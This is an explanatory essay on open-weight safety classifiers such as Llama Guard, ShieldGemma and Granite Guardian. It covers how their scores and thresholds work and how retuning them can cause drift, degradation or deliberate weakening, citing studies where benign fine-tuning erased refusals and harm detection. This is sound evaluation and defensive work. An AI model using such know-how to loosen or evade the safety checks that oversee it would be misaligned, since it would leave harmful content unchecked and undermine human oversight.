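# Responsibility and drift when downstream users retune open safety classifiers

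## What open safety classifiers are and why users retune them

A safety classifier is a model that labels text or images as allowed or harmful under a written policy. Engineers also call it a guard model or a moderation model. Platforms use safety classifiers to check users' posts, and chatbot companies use them to check users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Some have open weights, which means anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model, run it on their own machines and alter it. Meta released one, Llama Guard, in December 2023. Google, IBM, OpenAI, Alibaba and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI have released others.

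Anyone who downloads an open safety classifier can train it further on their own examples. This is called retuning when it is done by someone other than the original developer. A retuned classifier may fit its new users' rules better than the original did, but it may also miss harm that the original caught, and the people who run it may not know. At least two organisations have shaped the retuned classifier, and it takes some work to determine which of them should be held responsible for a failure.

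### One message, from start to finish

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that accompanied Meta's first release of the system, illustrates it with a short conversation. A user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot tells them to steal one from the zoo.

Before the chatbot sees the question, the operator's software pastes it into a template for Llama Guard. The template contains an instruction, a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation so far and the required output format. Llama Guard is a language model, so it responds by generating text, in this case the single word "safe". Asking about tigers breaks no rule, so the question goes through to the chatbot. Once the chatbot has replied, the software fills in the template again, this time with an instruction to judge the chatbot's side of the conversation. Llama Guard now outputs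 "unsafe", followed on a second line by the code for criminal planning. The software then withholds the reply, replaces it with a refusal or only logs it, depending on what the operator has chosen.

Some products check only the user's prompt or only the model's output. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a 2026 comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, points out that blocking a prompt early saves the cost of running the main model. Checking the output catches harmful answers to innocent questions.

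Behind the word "unsafe" there is a number. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the documentation for the third version, explains that the probability on the first token serves as the classifier's score. Google's family, ShieldGemma, works in much the same way. Its template asks whether the content violates a stated principle, and the score compares the two possible answers:

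score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The full formula in Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) has two extra settings, a temperature and a small constant. Raising either one pulls scores towards 0.5. Google's team switched both off for its tests, leaving the plain ratio. If the model gives the tiger reply a probability of 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

A threshold turns the score into a decision. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *ShieldGemma* describes a default threshold of 0.5, with content passing if it scores below that. The operator blocks the tiger reply at 0.5, but raising the threshold to 0.8 lets it reach the user even though its score hasn't changed. Some operators use bands instead. IBM's *What is Granite Guardian?* suggests reviewing content that scores between 0.4 and 0.7, and flagging or restricting content that scores 0.8 or higher.

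A classifier's decision depends on the weights, the policy text and the threshold. Retuning changes the weights, but an operator can change the threshold, and often the policy text, in a minute without any training.

### Recall, precision and what the scores hide

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

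Meta's documentation for the newest version, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, reports a recall of 69%, a false positive rate of 11% and an F1 of 61% on chatbot replies in English. In ToxicChat, a test set of real prompts to a public chatbot, about 7% of messages are harmful. If 70 of 1,000 messages were harmful, a classifier with the same recall and false positive rate would catch 48 of them, miss 22, and flag 102 harmless messages. Two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms, and its F1 would drop to about 44% solely because the mix of messages is different.

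The choice of test matters at least as much. Meta's documentation for Llama Guard 3 reports an F1 of 94% and a false positive rate of 4% on English replies. The Llama Guard 4 page lists improvements over that same model on a different in-house test, which imply that Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 53% and a false positive rate of 14% there. Averaging may explain part of the gap, since the later figures weight thirteen categories equally. Still, an F1 score for any classifier, original or retuned, is hard to interpret without knowing what the test contained.

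Benchmark scores are also harder to interpret when the benchmark and the classifier define harm differently. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 open classifiers on 79,331 English samples. Llama Guard 4 caught 33% of the harmful ones and the 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught 25%, although about four in five of their flags were right. The researchers call such models dangerously conservative. That partly overstates the problem, because their benchmark counts profanity as harm and Llama Guard's list of harms doesn't include it, so a classifier that followed its own policy perfectly would still score lower. Llama Guard's recall was 12% on profanity and 81% on violence. But the difference in policy doesn't explain all the misses, since hate is on Meta's list and recall on hate speech was also only 33%.

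The same benchmark shows how much one setting can change a classifier's results. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", for content that some operators would block and others would not. When Harsh and colleagues counted this label as unsafe, recall was 84% and precision was 69%. Counting it as safe lowered recall to 47% and raised precision to 89%.

### The main families

| Family | Maker | Latest version, late 2026 | Output | Policy |
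|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | Llama Guard 4 (12B), text and images | "safe" or "unsafe", plus category codes | 14 built-in categories; users can reword them |
| ShieldGemma | Google | ShieldGemma 2 (4B) for images; ShieldGemma 1 (2B, 9B, 27B) for text | text version: "Yes" or "No", read as a score | a principle supplied with the request |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | 2024 release (7B) | separate verdicts on the prompt, the reply and whether the reply is a refusal | fixed |
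| Granite Guardian | IBM | 4.1 (8B) | "yes" or "no", with optional reasoning | built-in criteria or the user's own |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 2025 release (0.6B, 4B, 8B) | "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", plus category | nine fixed categories |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 2025 preview (20B, 120B) | a verdict with written reasoning | the user's own |

The sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. IBM describes Granite Guardian 4.1 as a direct replacement for version 3.3, and Ollama, a tool for running models locally, dates it to April 2026. IBM's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* describes the later Granite 4.2 release, which consists of language and speech models. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two variants of Alibaba's family. One judges a finished text, and the other checks a reply token by token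 while the chatbot is writing it.

The last column of the table matters most for retuning. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard apply a fixed list of harms that their developers settled during training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers of a traditional classifier label thousands of examples under a policy, and the model infers the policy from the labels without being given its text. Changing the policy therefore requires retraining. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator writes the policy and sends it with each item, so the policy can be changed by editing a document. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies for young users in this form.

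Llama Guard falls between the two designs. It has a default list of categories, but the list is in the prompt template, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* says users can rewrite the category descriptions there. When training the first version, Inan and colleagues removed categories at random from the prompts, and if they removed the category an example violated, they changed the example's label to "safe". This was meant to teach the model to judge only by the list in its prompt.

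Open safety models increasingly accept policies written by their users. Ponak, in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, writes that this is true of the vast majority of those released in 2026 or added that year to a collection kept by the non-profit ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools). Ponak also cautions that it is unsettled how faithfully these models follow a supplied policy when it conflicts with what they learned in training. Written policies can replace some retuning, but retuning is still useful. OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform its own gpt-oss-safeguard.

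### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. The software runs the model on a batch of examples, compares the outputs with the correct labels, and adjusts the weights to make the correct labels slightly more probable. It repeats this for thousands of batches.

Meta made Llama Guard itself by retuning Llama 2, a general language model with seven billion parameters. Inan and colleagues had 13,997 labelled prompts and replies, kept a quarter of them for testing, and trained for 500 steps on one machine with eight graphics processors. A university group or a mid-sized company can afford that much computing, though labelling the data is often harder.

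Full fine-tuning can change any weight, including weights that help detect harms absent from the new examples. The balance of safe and unsafe examples also matters. While building Qwen3Guard, the Qwen Team found that doubling the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, from an even split, made the model more permissive, so that it labeled borderline items safe that it had previously labeled unsafe. A user who adds harmless examples to reduce false alarms could cause the same shift without changing the written policy.

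Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, takes fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, whose output is added to theirs. A language model's weights are stored in large grids of numbers. For a grid with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts almost 16.8 million numbers. LoRA instead trains two thin grids, one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. Together, the two thin grids contain 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. Their product can express only simple patterns of change (hence "low-rank"), but these are usually enough to teach a new labelling task.

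A LoRA adapter is a small separate file that a user can attach to a model or remove. IBM publishes adapters that fit Granite Guardian to narrower jobs. The hosting company Cloudflare offers Llama Guard 3 as a service, and its *llama-guard-3-8b* lists the model as supporting LoRA. NVIDIA used LoRA to turn Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.1 into a safety classifier with NVIDIA's risk categories in place of Meta's (*llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*).

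### Why users retune

The most obvious reason to retune a classifier is that the user's policy differs from the one built into it. Llama Guard 4 treats erotica and specialised medical, financial or legal advice as hazards, but a romance publisher may sell erotica, and a hospital's chatbot may exist to give medical advice. The original Llama Guard had an even stricter rule. If a person expressed an intent to harm themselves, any reply without links to health resources was a violation, however supportive it was. A crisis service might well want a different rule. Rewording or dropping a category is sometimes enough. It won't help a gaming forum that wants to catch posts about cheating, an example OpenAI gives, because standard harm lists have no category for cheating.

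Language is another reason users retune classifiers. Meta reports that Llama Guard 4's average recall is 69% in English but 43% across seven other languages. IBM trained and tested Granite Guardian only on English, so an operator in Jakarta or Warsaw who uses it will mostly be screening messages in languages IBM never tested. Specialised vocabulary causes a similar problem within one language, since words that signal danger in ordinary chat may be routine among pharmacists or security researchers.

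Users also retune classifiers to reduce false alarms. Meta warns that adding Llama Guard 3 to a system may increase refusals of harmless prompts. Operators who see too many false alarms can raise the threshold, but that lets more harmful content through in every category. Retraining the classifier on the harmless messages it keeps flagging seems more precise. The Qwen Team did something similar in its original training, pairing "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the model would not learn to associate the word "make" with harm.

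Reducing delay and expense is another reason to retune a small classifier. Artificial Analysis calls a guard model "a tax on every request" because each check adds both. Models that reason at length before answering add the most, and OpenAI says that internally it runs small, fast classifiers first to select what its own reasoning model should examine. A small model retuned for one narrow task can do this first check. Ponak notes that some developers now keep their safety models small partly so that others can fine-tune them.

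Makers' documents and ROOST's articles show why someone would retune a classifier, but not how often people do it for each reason. The makers clearly expect retuning. Google DeepMind says on its product page for the ShieldGemma family, *ShieldGemma 2*, that the models "can be fine-tuned for your specific use case". Meta's first Llama Guard paper encouraged researchers to "further develop and adapt" the weights.

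### The parties

The releaser is the organisation that first publishes a classifier, the retuner trains it further, and the deployer runs it in a product or on a platform. The deployer may retune the classifier itself or download a stranger's retuned copy from a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face where developers publish and fetch models. A releaser can also be a downstream user. NVIDIA, for example, released the Nemotron classifier and is a downstream user of Meta's Llama.

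Everyone else belongs to the affected public, meaning the people whose messages the classifier judges and the people who receive threats or self-harm instructions it misses. *WildGuard* (2024) warns deployers that the model's mistakes can let harmful requests and replies through. The public gets no such warning and usually cannot find out which classifier is in use or whose copy it is. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes how residents of Scunthorpe, England, could not sign up for the internet service AOL in 1996 because a profanity filter caught four letters in the town's name.

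## What drift means, and how it differs from a change of policy

People use "drift" for almost any change in a classifier's behavior over time, whatever the cause. That usage is too broad for deciding whether something has gone wrong. When a hospital retunes a classifier to permit medical advice, it wants the classifier to make different decisions about that advice. If the same training also makes the classifier miss threats of violence, that is a fault, and the hospital may not know about it.

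Drift in this broad sense covers four different things. In an intended change of policy, the retuner adopts new rules and trains the classifier to follow them. Degradation is an unintended loss of correct decisions on content that the old and new rules treat alike. Weakening is a deliberate reduction in what the classifier detects, beyond what the policy in force calls for. Staleness occurs without retuning, when the content or the policy changes but the model stays the same. One copy can show several of these at once, so it helps to have a way to sort individual decisions.

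### A test for regressions

The old policy is p0 and the new one is p1. The original classifier is f0 and the retuned copy is f1. For a message x, p0(x) is the correct label under the old policy, either harmful or allowed, and f0(x) is the label the original classifier gives it. "Classifier" here includes the weights, the threshold and the policy text in the prompt.

The old and new policies give different results for some messages, so p0(x) ≠ p1(x). *Case as Judge* (2026), which presents a moderation system built to follow changing rules without retraining, notes that this can happen when a new policy adds labels, moves the boundaries of old ones or attaches different outcomes to the same content. If the original followed the old policy on such a message and the copy follows the new one, the changed decision is intended. If the copy still follows the old policy, the retuning has failed on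 that message.

On the remaining messages p0(x) = p1(x), and the change of policy gives no reason for a different decision. A message that f0 got right and f1 gets wrong is a regression. One that f0 got wrong and f1 gets right is a repair. Then

degradation = regressions − repairs, counted only where p0 and p1 agree.

A negative result means that the copy has improved.

This way of counting comes from image recognition. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, called the two events negative and positive flips. They compared two copies of one network that differed only in their random starting values. Both copies were right on 78.3% of the test images, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of them. If those disagreements split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would break 5.2% of the answers without changing the accuracy figure. The problem also occurs in language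 models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example from Alibaba's Qwen, in which the older model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth but the newer one named the howler monkey.

### An example with 100,000 messages

Suppose the policy has not changed, so p0 and p1 agree everywhere. A platform receives 100,000 messages, 1% of them harmful. The original classifier has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate. Someone retunes a copy to reduce false positives, and the copy has 80% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate.

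| | Original | Retuned copy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught, out of 1,000 | 900 | 800 |
| Harmful messages missed | 100 | 200 |
| False alarms, out of 99,000 harmless messages | 1,980 | 495 |
| Accuracy | 97.9% | 99.3% |
| Precision | 31% | 62% |
| F1 | 46% | 70% |

Accuracy, precision and F1 all improve even though the number of missed harmful messages doubles. Harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so accuracy mostly reflects false alarms. A classifier that flagged nothing would be more accurate than the original, at 99.0%.

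Real platforms have similar proportions. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged 2.7% of them harmful. Bluesky's own moderation system raised no false alarms on these posts but caught only 12% of the harmful ones. It was still right about more than 97% of the posts. Individual categories of harm are rarer still. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20% to 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026.

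Like accuracy, the formula for degradation can hide a decline on harmful messages if it pools all the messages. Regressions minus repairs come to 100 on the harmful messages and −1,485 on the harmless ones, and the total of −1,385 looks like a large improvement. Anyone applying the test therefore has to count harmful and harmless messages separately, and preferably each category of harm too. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four generations of Llama Guard on 23 kinds of content that Instagram's rules forbid. Average F1 rose from 0.29 in the first generation to 0.61 in the fourth, but F1 on hate speech fell from 0.78 to 0.73 between the third and the fourth.

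Totals also don't show how many regressions occurred. If the copy's 200 misses include all 100 of the original's, there are 100 regressions and no repairs, but if they include none of them, there are 200 regressions and 100 repairs. Finding the actual number requires comparing the two classifiers' results message by message. The regression rate also depends on the denominator, since 100 regressions are 0.1% of all messages but 11% of the harmful messages that the original caught.

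A platform might knowingly accept this trade. Its reviewers would have 1,295 flags to read instead of 2,880, which could be sensible for a mild kind of harm. The extra misses would then count as weakening because someone chose them, whether or not the choice was a bad one.

The platform could get the same totals without any training. Suppose the original classifier blocks messages scoring 0.5 or more, and 100 of the harmful messages it catches and 1,485 of its false alarms score between 0.5 and 0.8. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would reproduce the right-hand column exactly. But the message-by-message comparison would differ, because a higher threshold can only remove flags, so it can't catch any harmful messages the original missed. Retuning can both add and remove flags.

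Meta announced a change of this sort in January 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that it would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States, with the prevalence of violating content largely unchanged in most areas. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* pointed to the exceptions in the same figures. That looks like the trade-off in the table, but Meta's figures can't isolate the effect of the threshold, because Meta loosened its rules on hate speech in the same period. Posts that the old rules banned and the new ones allow no longer count as violations.

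### Four hard cases

Suppose a charity that advises drug users takes a classifier whose policy forbids all advice about illegal drugs and retunes a copy to permit talk about dosage. The two policies differ on a question about a safe dose of MDMA, so the copy's new decision is intended. Both policies forbid offers to sell pills, so letting those through would be a regression. A question about how many pills would be fatal concerns dosage but may also be a sign of suicidal intent, and the charity can't classify the copy's decision as intended or mistaken until its policy covers such questions.

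Many retuners will never write such a policy down, but an outsider may still be able to infer part of it from the classifier's decisions. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to label conversations as if talk of drugs were safe, then as if talk of weapons were safe. They fitted a simple, readable model to each set of labels, using features such as whether a text mentions ammunition. Comparing the two models showed which topic GPT-4o had been told to treat as safe in each case. Real organisations' policies differ less neatly than these two, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

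Reclaimed slurs are a harder case, because the right label depends on who is speaking. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people from communities targeted by three slurs to judge 100 posts for each slur. The annotators said whether they would want a post reported if its author belonged to the community, and whether they would if the author did not. Their answers often changed. Google's Perspective API, which scores the toxicity of text, can't make that distinction. For the n-word, its scores differed from the share of annotators wanting a report by 0.42 on average when the annotators imagined a Black author, and by 0.14 when they imagined an author outside the community.

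In the test's notation, x has to include the speaker as well as the words. A classifier that receives only the words must treat both speakers alike. If the original always flags the slur and the copy never does, the copy is right about members of the community, as intended, but wrong about outsiders who use the word as an attack. The errors on outsiders are regressions, and further training on text alone cannot remove them where the wording is identical. The deployer has to supply more context or decide which error it prefers.

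A firm might drop a category, such as harassment, because reviewing the flags costs too much. Under its new internal policy, every harassing message that now passes is an intended change. But if its public rules still forbid harassment, the policy its users rely on has not changed, and the same decisions are deliberate regressions, or weakening. The firm's motive doesn't determine which description is right, since a firm may also save money by openly narrowing its rules. An auditor can run the test against both policies and report how far the results differ, but counting decisions can't show which policy the firm ought to have followed, because that depends on its obligations.

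The last case is a classifier that nobody has changed for two years. Here f1 = f0, so there are no regressions or repairs, and the classifier will always get the same score on the same test set. But it can still be stale if the deployer has changed its rules in the meantime, because it will be wrong wherever it still follows the old ones. Pasting the new rules into the prompt may not be enough. On the random Bluesky posts, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model Meta built it from, and Majumdar and colleagues could not close the gap by giving Llama Guard Bluesky's full policy.

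Language changes too. "Gammon", a word for ham, has also become a political insult in Britain. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and found that most got worse at recognising hateful posts as the posts became more recent. The F1 score of GPT-4o, the best of the models, fell from 0.76 to 0.60.

Much of that fall probably comes from the smaller share of hateful posts in the 2022 sample, which lowers F1 even if a classifier's recall and false positive rate stay the same. One small model in the experiment never correctly flagged a hateful post, so its score on the other posts depends almost entirely on how common those posts were. That score implies that hateful posts made up about half of the 2017 sample and 29% of the 2022 sample. With its 2017 recall and false positive rate, GPT-4o would have had an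 F1 of about 0.63 on the 2022 mix, which leaves only 0.03 of the fall for new language to explain.

The same researchers' second experiment avoids this problem. They took 341 sentences and swapped one word in each for a recent coinage with the same meaning, such as "doomscrolling". The correct label stayed the same, but six of the 20 models labelled the two versions differently in more than 10% of the pairs. High rankings on ordinary, undated benchmarks did not predict high rankings in either experiment. *HALTT* (2026), which introduces a historical dictionary of hateful terms, also cites studies from 2020 and 2022 in which hate speech classifiers did sharply worse on text written long before or after their training data. So classifiers do go stale as language changes, but none of these studies retested an open guard model after leaving it unchanged for two years, and the size of the loss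 there is a guess. To measure it, a deployer needs freshly collected messages, because a test set from the year of release cannot contain words coined later.

### If annotators disagree

The test assumes that each message has a correct label under each policy. A sceptic can object that harm has no ground truth, because people label the same message differently, and that a "regression" is therefore only a disagreement with whoever labelled the test set.

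Both language models and people often disagree about labels. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label conversations about drugs and weapons, and each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, assembled 32,460 conversations and accepted a label only if three language models agreed both on whether the conversation was unsafe and on which categories it violated. They sent the remaining 12,327, or 38%, to human judges. In the study of reclaimed slurs, the annotators belonged to the communities concerned, but their agreement was still little better than chance. No question scored above 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

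But people disagree for different reasons. Oesterling and colleagues separate mistakes about the task, vague policies and real differences in values. They found examples of the first two in 350 chatbot conversations rated by 123 people. Some raters mistakenly marked a conversation unsafe because the user had been offensive, although the instructions were to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging an offensive remark, which the instructions did not clearly cover. The sceptic's case is strongest when disagreement comes from differences in values. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) argues that disagreement about toxicity may reflect several coherent readings of a text, whereas disagreement about a handwritten digit is more likely to be error.

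*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) shows how much a written policy can increase agreement between annotators. The researchers divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave each group the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered whether they personally found each post hateful, and their agreement was 0.20 on a similar scale. The second group received detailed guidelines and answered whether each post met the criteria, and their agreement was 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition of hate speech, and their agreement was 0.15. The short definition evidently did not increase agreement, and people fell back on their own views.

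The objection therefore applies strongly to the question "is this hateful?" and much less to "does this policy forbid it?" Two platforms with different policies can correctly give the same post opposite labels. This requires precisely worded policies. *CoPE* (2025), which describes a small model trained to follow supplied policies, contrasts a ban on "offensive content about protected groups" with one that defines violence and lists the groups. Under the vague version, the model has to rely on general associations about what is offensive. In Majumdar and colleagues' study, two of the researchers labelled posts under Bluesky's categories and reached an agreement of 0.81, although members of one research team are more likely to agree than strangers.

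Even the annotators with detailed guidelines differed on about 6% of their paired judgements, and some of that disagreement will never go away. Without ground truth, an auditor can still run f0 and f1 on the same fixed set of messages and record where their decisions differ. In the example, they would differ on between 1,585 and 2,775 of the 100,000 messages. Only those messages need a human verdict, because a message can't be a regression or a repair if both classifiers agree on it.

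Errors in those verdicts still matter because harm is rare. In the smallest case, the copy newly misses 100 harmful messages and clears 1,485 false alarms. If annotators get 5% of the labels wrong, they would mark 5 of the 100 as harmless and about 74 of the 1,485 as harmful, so the auditor would report 169 new misses instead of 100. A second reader should check every message that the first one marks as harmful. The auditor should count the messages on which the readers still disagree separately, and publish that count with the policy text and the test set so that others can repeat the comparison. If all the readers agree that 80 of the newly missed messages break the policy, those 80 are still a loss even if another 20 are disputed.

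## How ordinary fine-tuning degrades a classifier

Retuning a classifier to correct one kind of mistake can cause regressions on unrelated messages. Each of the classifier's weights affects many decisions, so training that changes one decision tends to change others.

A toy classifier shows how fine-tuning degrades a classifier. It starts each message's total at −2, adds 3 if the message contains "kill", subtracts 1 for "process", adds 0.5 for "you" and ignores all other words. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−total)) turns the total into a score between 0 and 1, and the classifier flags scores of 0.5 or more. "I'll kill you" has a total of 1.5 and a score of 0.82. "Kill the process", a routine phrase in computing, has a total of 0 and a score of 0.50, so the classifier flags it too.

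An IT help desk trains the classifier to treat that phrase as harmless. The right answer is 0, so the error is the current score. At each step, the usual training rule subtracts this error from every number that contributed to the score, which here means the starting value and the weights for "kill" and "process".

| Training steps | Score of "Kill the process" | Score of "I'll kill you" |
|---|---|---|
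| 0 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.48 |

After three steps, the classifier lets the threat through, even though nobody labelled it harmless, because its score depended on the starting value and the weight for "kill", and both have dropped by 0.8. The lower starting value also makes every other harmful message harder to catch, even one that shares no words with the training example. The first step had already fixed the false alarm, so the other two only made the classifier worse at catching harmful messages. If the help desk had included "I'll kill you" in the training data, labelled harmful, that example would have pushed the starting value and the weight back up.

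Large language models learn on the same principle. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, describe fine-tuning as a search for the change in weights, Δθ, that minimises

Σ −log p(aᵢ | xᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ is the original weights, xᵢ is an input from the new training set and aᵢ is the output the trainer wants for it. The sum covers only the new examples. If a change in the weights fits all of them but ruins the detection of suicide threats, the loss doesn't reflect the damage. Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting. It can still happen with LoRA, because the adapter affects the result for every message, including messages unlike any in the training set.

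### Earlier findings in chat models

Qi and colleagues trained two chatbot models, Meta's Llama 2 Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. Both models then helped with more harmful requests than before. The damage was smaller than from training on harmful examples, but it occurred without any bad intent from the trainer. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same effect in Llama 2 and another open model, Mistral, after training on school mathematics, sentiment labelling or code.

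Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether the new content or the training procedure makes a fine-tuned model less safe. They had a small Llama model answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then trained it on its own answers. The resulting model was much less harmful than copies trained on the original answers to the same questions. That fits the formula, because training a model on targets it would have produced anyway changes it little. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, cut harmful output by up to 41% by adding well-chosen safety examples amounting to 0.05% of the training data, so including a few old decisions in the loss evidently protects many others.

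Fraser and colleagues also showed how unstable these measurements are. They counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each of 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, or saved copies of a model, fulfilled. In the most extreme case, copies that differed only in their random seed fulfilled anywhere from 73% to 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40 requests. The seed fixes chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples.

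The choice of benchmark can even determine whether fine-tuning appears to make a model safer or less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics. The resulting model was safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another.

These were all chat models, whose safety consists largely of refusing requests. A safety classifier labels content instead, and users who retune one usually train it on more labeled examples. Those examples might preserve the classifier's earlier decisions or overwrite them more directly than fine-tuning overwrites a chat model's refusals.

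### Three classifiers trained on chat data

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0 (2B), WildGuard (7B) and Meta's Llama Guard 3 (8B) on ordinary questions and answers from Alpaca, none of them harmful. They trained a LoRA adapter for each classifier on 2,000 random examples for three epochs, or passes through the data. At 32 examples per update, that makes about 188 updates.

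The researchers then gave each model 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for keywords. They counted an output as a refusal if it explicitly declined, as compliance if it supplied harmful content, and as ambiguous if it did neither.

| Before → after | Granite Guardian | WildGuard | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 85% → 0% | 35% → 5% | 5% → 15% |
| Compliance | 0% → 0% | 0% → 5% | 5% → 10% |
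| Ambiguous | 15% → 100% | 65% → 90% | 90% → 75% |
| Distance between clusters | 12.19 → 0.00 | 11.03 → 7.94 | 12.34 → 9.97 |
| Fisher score | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.97 → 1.01 | 0.62 → 0.47 |
| CKA with the original | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.83 | 1.00 → 0.83 |

The lower half of the table describes the inside of the models. Each layer of a language model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. In WildGuard and Llama Guard the list has 4,096 numbers. Hossain and colleagues treated the last layer's list as a point in space and checked whether 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts formed separate clusters. The distance in the table is the distance between the centres of the two clusters. Widely scattered clusters can overlap even if their centres are far apart, so the Fisher score takes the scatter into account:

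Fisher score = distance between centres / (spread of harmful cluster + spread of harmless cluster)

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the points representing all the prompts are arranged before and after training. It is 1 if the prompts keep the same relations to one another, even if the whole arrangement has moved, and 0 if none of the old arrangement remains.

The researchers also picked out 32 directions in this space that they took to represent the distinction between harmful and harmless, and measured how much of the movement during training lay along them. The share was 77% in Granite Guardian, 65% in WildGuard and 51% in Llama Guard.

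They derived a specialisation hypothesis from these results. A general chat model, they suggest, spreads its knowledge of harm widely, while a classifier concentrates it in a few directions. This would make the classifier efficient but brittle, because training that disturbs those directions destroys all of that knowledge at once. If the hypothesis is right, classifiers are more fragile under retuning than the chatbots they protect.

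### Forgetting, a lost format or a broken model

Twenty prompts are enough to show that Granite Guardian's behavior changed. The 95% intervals for 17 refusals out of 20 and for none out of 20 are about 62–97% and 0–17%, which don't overlap. The evidence for the other two models is much weaker. WildGuard went from seven refusals to one, with overlapping intervals of 15–59% and 0–25%, and Llama Guard went from one to three. Each condition also appears to rest on a single training run, and Fraser and colleagues' results across seeds show how misleading one run can be.

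The more serious problem is that the refusal rate doesn't track how well a classifier detects harm. Llama Guard refused only 5% of the harmful prompts before anyone retrained it, and 90% of its outputs counted as ambiguous. Yet the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the same Llama Guard an F1 of 99% on the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, and WildGuard scores almost as high. A classifier that catches nearly everything can fail the keyword test because its job is to write "unsafe", which is not a refusal. A drop in the refusal rate after retraining therefore can't establish that detection has been lost.

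Granite Guardian's 85% is odd for the same reason, since that model normally answers "yes" or "no". The experiment may have sent it the prompts as plain chat, without its classification template, and it may then have responded like the chat model IBM built it from. If so, the experiment measured leftover chat behavior. Hossain and colleagues did not report how many prompts each classifier labelled harmful, which deployers need to know.

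The training data raises a similar doubt. A hospital that wants its classifier to permit medical advice would train it on messages labelled "safe" or "unsafe". Alpaca's targets are recipes, explanations and short essays, so three classifiers trained on them stopped classifying and wrote prose. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw the reverse when they trained a Qwen chat model on multiple-choice science questions and it began answering safety prompts with single letters. Llama Guard, acting as judge, marked many of those letters as harmful, which made the model's loss of ability look like a loss of safety.

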